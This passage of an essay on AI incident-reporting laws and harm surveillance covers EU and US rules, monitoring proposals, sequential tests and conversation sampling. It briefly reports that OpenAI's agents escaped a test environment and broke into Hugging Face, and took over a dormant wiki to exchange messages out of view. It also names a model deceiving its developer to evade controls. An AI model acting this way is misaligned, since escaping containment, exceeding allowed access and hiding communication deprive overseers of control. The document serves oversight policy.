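The large fall in serious injuries makes a lower death rate likely, but it does not show how much lower. Estimating that would require assuming that Waymo's serious crashes are fatal as often as those of human drivers, and the human ratio of serious to less severe crashes has already failed to hold for Waymo.

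## Reporting laws and the design of surveillance

Few AI products have public records as complete as those for Waymo's cars. Lawmakers in Europe and the United States have now written incident-reporting rules for AI companies more generally. These rules mostly cover disasters and other serious incidents, and contain little about milder harm or the number of people using a product.

### What companies must report

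The European Union's AI Act has separate rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and for the general-purpose models behind chatbots. Under Article 73, providers of high-risk systems must report any "serious incident". DLA Piper (2025) quotes a definition that includes a death and serious harm to health, property or the environment. The European Commission's *Article 73* gives providers up to 15 days to report an incident after they learn of it, or two days if it seriously disrupts critical infrastructure. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance* gives a ten-day limit for deaths.

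Article 73 was due to apply from August 2026, but a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus has delayed the rules for high-risk systems. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for most stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* says the delay applies to sections 1 to 3 of the Act's chapter III. Article 73 is in chapter IX, but the delayed sections include the test for whether a system is high-risk, so companies will probably have little to report under Article 73 before December 2027. Even then, most chatbots would fall outside it, because the Act's list of high-risk uses covers areas such as hiring, education and policing.

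Chatbots are more likely to come under Article 55, which covers the most capable general-purpose models. Their providers must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". OpenAI has signed a code of practice that sets reporting deadlines of five days for cybersecurity breaches and 15 days for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, according to TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

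The wiki incident shows how much these rules depend on someone noticing a problem. OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German-language site for two months and exchanged messages there in about 18,000 posts. Outside researchers discovered this, and OpenAI later filed a report. TNW points out that no deadline clearly applied, since nobody had shown any measurable harm. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been and where the EU was affected.

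In the United States, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 require developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents", which all three laws define in the same way. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists four kinds:

- harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage, for example through an AI-assisted biological weapon
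- theft of or tampering with a model's weights that leads to death or injury
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

A chatbot user's suicide would not normally fit any of these. Psychosis in a thousand users would not normally fit either, because they would have become ill through separate conversations rather than in a single incident.

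| Rule | What companies report | Deadline | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incidents involving high-risk systems | 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for critical infrastructure | National authorities, or the AI Office for some systems |
| EU code of practice | Serious incidents involving the most capable general-purpose models | 5 days for a cybersecurity breach, 15 for serious harm | AI Office |
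| California SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Office of Emergency Services, or police or a safety agency in the 24-hour cases |
| New York RAISE Act | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours | State government |
| Illinois SB 315 | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours, or 24 if death or serious injury is imminent | Emergency management agency and attorney general, or police or a safety agency in the 24-hour cases |
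| California SB 243 | Number of times the company referred users to crisis services | Yearly, from July 2027 | Office of Suicide Prevention, which publishes the data |

None of these rules requires companies to report how many people use their products. Under California's SB 53, an incident report only has to include the date, a short description, the reason the incident qualifies, and whether it involved the company's internal use of a model. The law also exempts these reports from the public records law, so the public will learn little about individual incidents. The state will publish an anonymised yearly summary from 2027.

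Arnold and Llerena (2026) argue in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that the state laws are too narrow even for the dangers they target. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Arnold and Llerena doubt that any of the three laws required OpenAI to report this, because the incident caused no injuries and little financial loss, and it is debatable whether the agents deceived OpenAI. Reports were supposed to prompt investigations, but a company may have to investigate an incident thoroughly to learn whether it must file a report.

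The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (SB 243, 2025) comes closest to counting milder harm. It covers "companion chatbots", which can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations, a definition broad enough that it may include ChatGPT. Operators must report each year how often they referred users to a crisis service, along with their procedures for handling suicidal thoughts. An earlier version of the bill would have required independent audits and two more informative counts: how often the operator detected suicidal thoughts in users, and how often the chatbot raised the subject first.

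The published counts will be hard to interpret. Suppose one operator reports 30,000 referrals and another reports 10,000. If the first has 30 million users and the second has 5 million, the first has half as many referrals per user. The law limits the report to the listed items, so an operator could not include its user numbers. Even if readers knew them, a high rate could mean either that an operator's users are more distressed or that it is better at recognising distress.

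### Proposals for wider monitoring

*Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, by Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, examines 11 reporting systems in fields such as medicine, aviation and cybersecurity, and proposes a similar system for AI. Developers would have to report a narrow set of severe events, while users and businesses could report lesser harms voluntarily. Agencies would extend their existing systems, so reports of faults in AI medical devices would go to the FDA. Regulators would revise the list of reportable events as they learned more, and outside researchers could study anonymised data.

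This design is good for discovering new kinds of severe harm, but it would measure milder harm poorly, because voluntary reports would have to pass much the same filters that keep mild harms out of the incident databases. Gailmard and colleagues suggest that reports may show that some harms are less numerous than expected, but a low number of voluntary reports is not enough to show this. They acknowledge that, without usage figures, reports are of little use for estimating the size of a risk.

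The American Medical Association asks for closer monitoring of individual products. In *Millions use chatbots for mental health. Accountability can't wait*, its chief executive, Whyte, wants Congress to require chatbots to disclose that they are machines, recognise crises and refer users to human help. Chatbots that diagnose or treat people would need FDA review, and products for children would have to meet higher standards. Developers would have to report serious incidents and keep evaluating how their products affect users. These evaluations could cover milder harm, but Whyte does not specify what developers should measure or who would check the results.

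*From Bans to Recalls* (Bernstein, 2026), a Brookings Institution policy brief, treats companion chatbots as a public health problem with three layers: a lack of safeguards against harms such as suicide, design that makes users emotionally dependent, and the loss of social skills. Bernstein proposes requiring companies to prove their products safe before selling them and allowing regulators to recall those already on the market. Most recalls in other industries are voluntary, but she argues that regulators' power to order one gives companies a reason to test more carefully.

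Bernstein takes milder harm seriously in her framework, since dependence and weaker social skills could affect many people who never have a crisis. But she treats some causal claims as settled, including that chatbots induce psychosis, when the evidence is still weak. Testing before release would miss rare dangers. If none of 1,570 users in a trial became psychotic, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 520 by the rule of three. Regulators would therefore need to monitor a chatbot after approving it, particularly if the company kept changing it.

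### Weak reports, privacy, company control and lawsuits

One objection to wider reporting is that regulators would receive more weak reports than they could handle, many of them about psychoses that would have happened anyway. Gailmard and colleagues would limit mandatory reports to a few severe events at first and expand the list later. Arnold and Llerena would accept a wider range of events where the report is short, and use narrow definitions for more demanding disclosures. Regulators can combine these approaches by collecting short reports on many cases and fully investigating only a few.

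Privacy is harder to reconcile with monitoring, because chat logs and medical records are among the most sensitive data people have. Whyte wants strict limits on how long companies keep conversations, and clear ways for users to delete them. A company could still draw a random sample before the deletion date, grade it without names attached, and keep only the grades. But researchers who later improved the grading method couldn't apply it to the deleted conversations. They could ask some users for permission to keep their conversations, though users who agree may differ from those who refuse. Linking conversations to hospital records would need stronger protection, such as individual consent or a secure facility that releases only totals.

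Companies also control most of the evidence. They decide which incidents qualify, and they cannot report what they have not noticed. Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks* explains that members of the public will also be able to report incidents, and that large developers will need annual independent audits. The audits, which begin in 2028, will check compliance with a law about catastrophic risk, so they may not examine chatbots' effects on ordinary users. To assess milder harm, an auditor would need to choose the sample of conversations and regrade part of it.

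Companies may fear that a report will help someone sue them. The European Commission says that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. Gailmard and colleagues would go further and shield companies from punitive enforcement if they report promptly and have not been wilfully negligent. They cite the American aviation system, which protects people who report their own mistakes. Such protection should cover the act of reporting but not the underlying harm, because otherwise a company could escape responsibility for a death by reporting it.

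Voluntary studies have a similar problem, because a company that looks for milder harm may create evidence against itself that its competitors don't have. Arnold and Llerena warn that companies may skip risk assessments, or do them badly, if only an assessment can trigger a duty to report. Requiring every large company to do the same minimum study would remove the advantage of not looking.

### Severe cases and a written trigger

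A better system could start with a public form for patients, relatives, doctors and companies to report deaths, hospital admissions and comparable harms. It would record which product the person used, how much they used it before the first symptoms, and what else might have caused the harm. Each person would have one record, however many news stories or lawsuits followed. The company would then have to preserve the conversations, the exact model and its instructions so that investigators could re-run the case.

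Regulators should decide in advance what will start an investigation, because after a famous death almost any number of reports can look alarming, even one that might have attracted no attention before. A written rule could allow an investigation after a single case if it revealed a fault that other users were likely to encounter, as the Cruise crash did. Otherwise, investigators would wait until the number of cases in a defined population had risen well above the expected number. A disproportionality alert from spontaneous reports could prompt a closer reading of those reports, but it should not be treated as a rise in the rate of cases.

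### Tests that allow repeated looks

Checking a count every month increases the risk of a false alarm. An ordinary statistical test with a 5% risk of a false alarm has that risk only if the analyst runs it once. If the analyst runs it 20 times, at even intervals, on accumulating data, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 25%.

A sequential test avoids this by setting a threshold that allows for repeated looks at the data. Gailmard and colleagues cite the Vaccine Safety Datalink, an American programme that uses medical records to monitor vaccines, as evidence that continuous sequential analysis can find signals faster.

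A simple version asks whether the rate of severe cases has doubled since a new model came out. Let *μ* be the number of cases that investigators would expect so far at the old rate, and *c* the number they have actually seen. The likelihood ratio divides the probability of seeing *c* cases if the rate has doubled by the probability if it has not. For rare, independent cases it is

2^*c* × e^(−*μ*)

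If the rate has not changed, this ratio has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, no matter how often investigators check it. They can therefore check every day and act as soon as it reaches 20.

| Cases expected so far | Cases needed for an alarm with one planned look | Cases needed with unlimited looks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 10 | 12 |
| 10 | 16 | 19 |
| 20 | 29 | 34 |

Allowing unlimited checks of the data means that each alarm requires a few more cases. If hospitals would normally expect one case a month and the true rate had doubled, the alarm would take about eight or nine months on average. A smaller rise would take longer to detect, and a group of hospitals covering more people would detect any given rise sooner.

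The test depends on an accurate expected number of cases, *μ*. If twice as many people start using the chatbot, *μ* must double too, or growth alone will set off the alarm. Doctors would also cause a false alarm if they began asking about chatbots halfway through. Spontaneous reports don't suit this test because publicity can suddenly multiply them. It should use cases from hospitals that look for them the same way before and after the new model appears.

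### A prompt study with a comparison group

An alarm about severe cases should lead quickly to a study of milder harm. To avoid months of delay, researchers can write the questionnaire, get ethical approval and arrange access to users before an alarm occurs. But a quick study can badly overstate the harm if it has no comparison group, as the first diet-pill surveys showed.

A company could provide a comparison group for a new version of its chatbot by running an A/B test, like the one OpenAI ran before the GPT-4o update. Researchers would add questions about sleep, mood, relationships and confidence in disputed beliefs, without telling people which version they had. They would also need a group with no chatbot to learn whether people would be better off without one.

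The number of people needed depends heavily on how common the problem already is. By the usual conventions, detecting a rise from *p*₁ to *p*₂ takes about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

people in each group. If 30% of people sleep badly anyway and the update raises this to 33%, the study needs about 3,760 people in each group. If the problem normally affects 1% of people and the update raises this to 4%, about 420 would be enough. The increase is three percentage points in both cases, but it is much easier to see against a low background rate.

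### How many conversations to sample

Companies also need to look for milder harm when there has been no alarm, since a harm that nobody recognises will never produce one. They could regularly grade a random sample of conversations. If a share *p* of conversations is harmful, the sample needed to estimate that share to within 20%, with 95% confidence, is

*n* = (1.96 / 0.2)² × (1 − *p*) / *p* ≈ 96 / *p*

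| Harmful conversations | Sample needed | Reading time at two minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 9,600 | 320 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 96,000 | 3,200 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 960,000 | 32,000 hours |
| 1 in 1 million | 96 million | 3.2 million hours |

In every row, the sample would contain about 96 harmful conversations, because the precision depends on how many the graders find. One person could read 96,000 conversations in about two working years. For anything much rarer, the company would have to rely on software, and even with a low false-alarm rate, false alarms could far outnumber real cases.

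Random samples therefore suit common harms, and reports suit rare ones. On a service with a billion conversations a month, a harm in one of every 10 million would occur 100 times a month, but a random sample of 96,000 conversations would have about a 1% chance of including any of them. If people reported 6% of the cases, in line with the median for drug reactions, regulators would receive about six reports a month. A harm in one of every 1,000 conversations would occur a million times a month. If none of the people affected realised it, there would be no reports, but the sample would contain about 96 examples.

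Measuring a change takes a larger sample. Showing that an update had reduced a harm by 20%, from 1 in 1,000 conversations to 1 in 1,250, would take about 353,000 conversations before the update and as many after it. Detecting a doubling, from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 500, would take about 23,500 in each period.

Sampling several conversations from the same person also gives less information than sampling the same number from different people, because one person's conversations tend to be alike. With ten conversations per user and a correlation of 0.3 between them, a company would need 3.7 times as many conversations, about 35,500 instead of 9,600. Sampling one conversation per user avoids this but cannot show whether the harm falls on many people or repeatedly on a few. To learn that, the company could follow a smaller random group of users over time, with their permission.

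Concentrating on risky topics can save a lot of reading. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 conversations is harmful, and that personal conversations make up 5% of the total but 80% of the harmful ones. Then 1.6% of personal conversations are harmful, and a sample of about 5,900 personal conversations would be enough to estimate that rate to within 20%. The company would still need a smaller sample from the rest, or it would miss the other 20% of the harm and any harm that moved to new topics.

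The grading method has to stay the same for a trend to be meaningful, however the conversations are sampled. If a company switches to a stricter grading model in June, harm will seem to rise that month. To correct for this, the company should grade one set of conversations with both models, measure the difference, and adjust the earlier figures. Clinicians who check the grades should not know which version of the chatbot produced each conversation.

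### A question in clinics and published usage

Chat logs cannot show which users were hospitalized, so clinics would have to identify them by routinely asking new psychiatric patients about chatbot use. The questions should cover the month before the first symptoms and the same month a year earlier, to help separate long-standing use from use that began as the person was becoming ill.

The number of patients needed is manageable. Suppose that 20% of patients with a first psychosis had used a chatbot daily before their symptoms began, compared with 10% of similar patients with other conditions. A study with about 200 people in each group could detect that difference. At the rate that Jongsma and colleagues found, an area with 750,000 adults of working age would have about 200 new cases of psychotic disorder a year. A difference would not prove that chatbots caused the psychoses, but it would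 be better evidence than the searches of existing notes in Denmark and at Vanderbilt. The difference would be smaller if chatbots had also contributed to the other patients' conditions.

Finally, companies should publish monthly figures for users, conversations and time spent, divided by model version, age group and broad purpose. A single worldwide total would hide too much. Suppose that a new version accounts for 10% of a chatbot's users but 40% of its severe cases. The rate among its users is then six times the rate among everyone else:

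(0.40 / 0.10) / (0.60 / 0.90) = 6

That would justify an urgent comparison of the two versions, though the first people to adopt a new version may also be the heaviest users. If the company also published how much time users spent on each version, investigators could check whether heavier use explained the difference.
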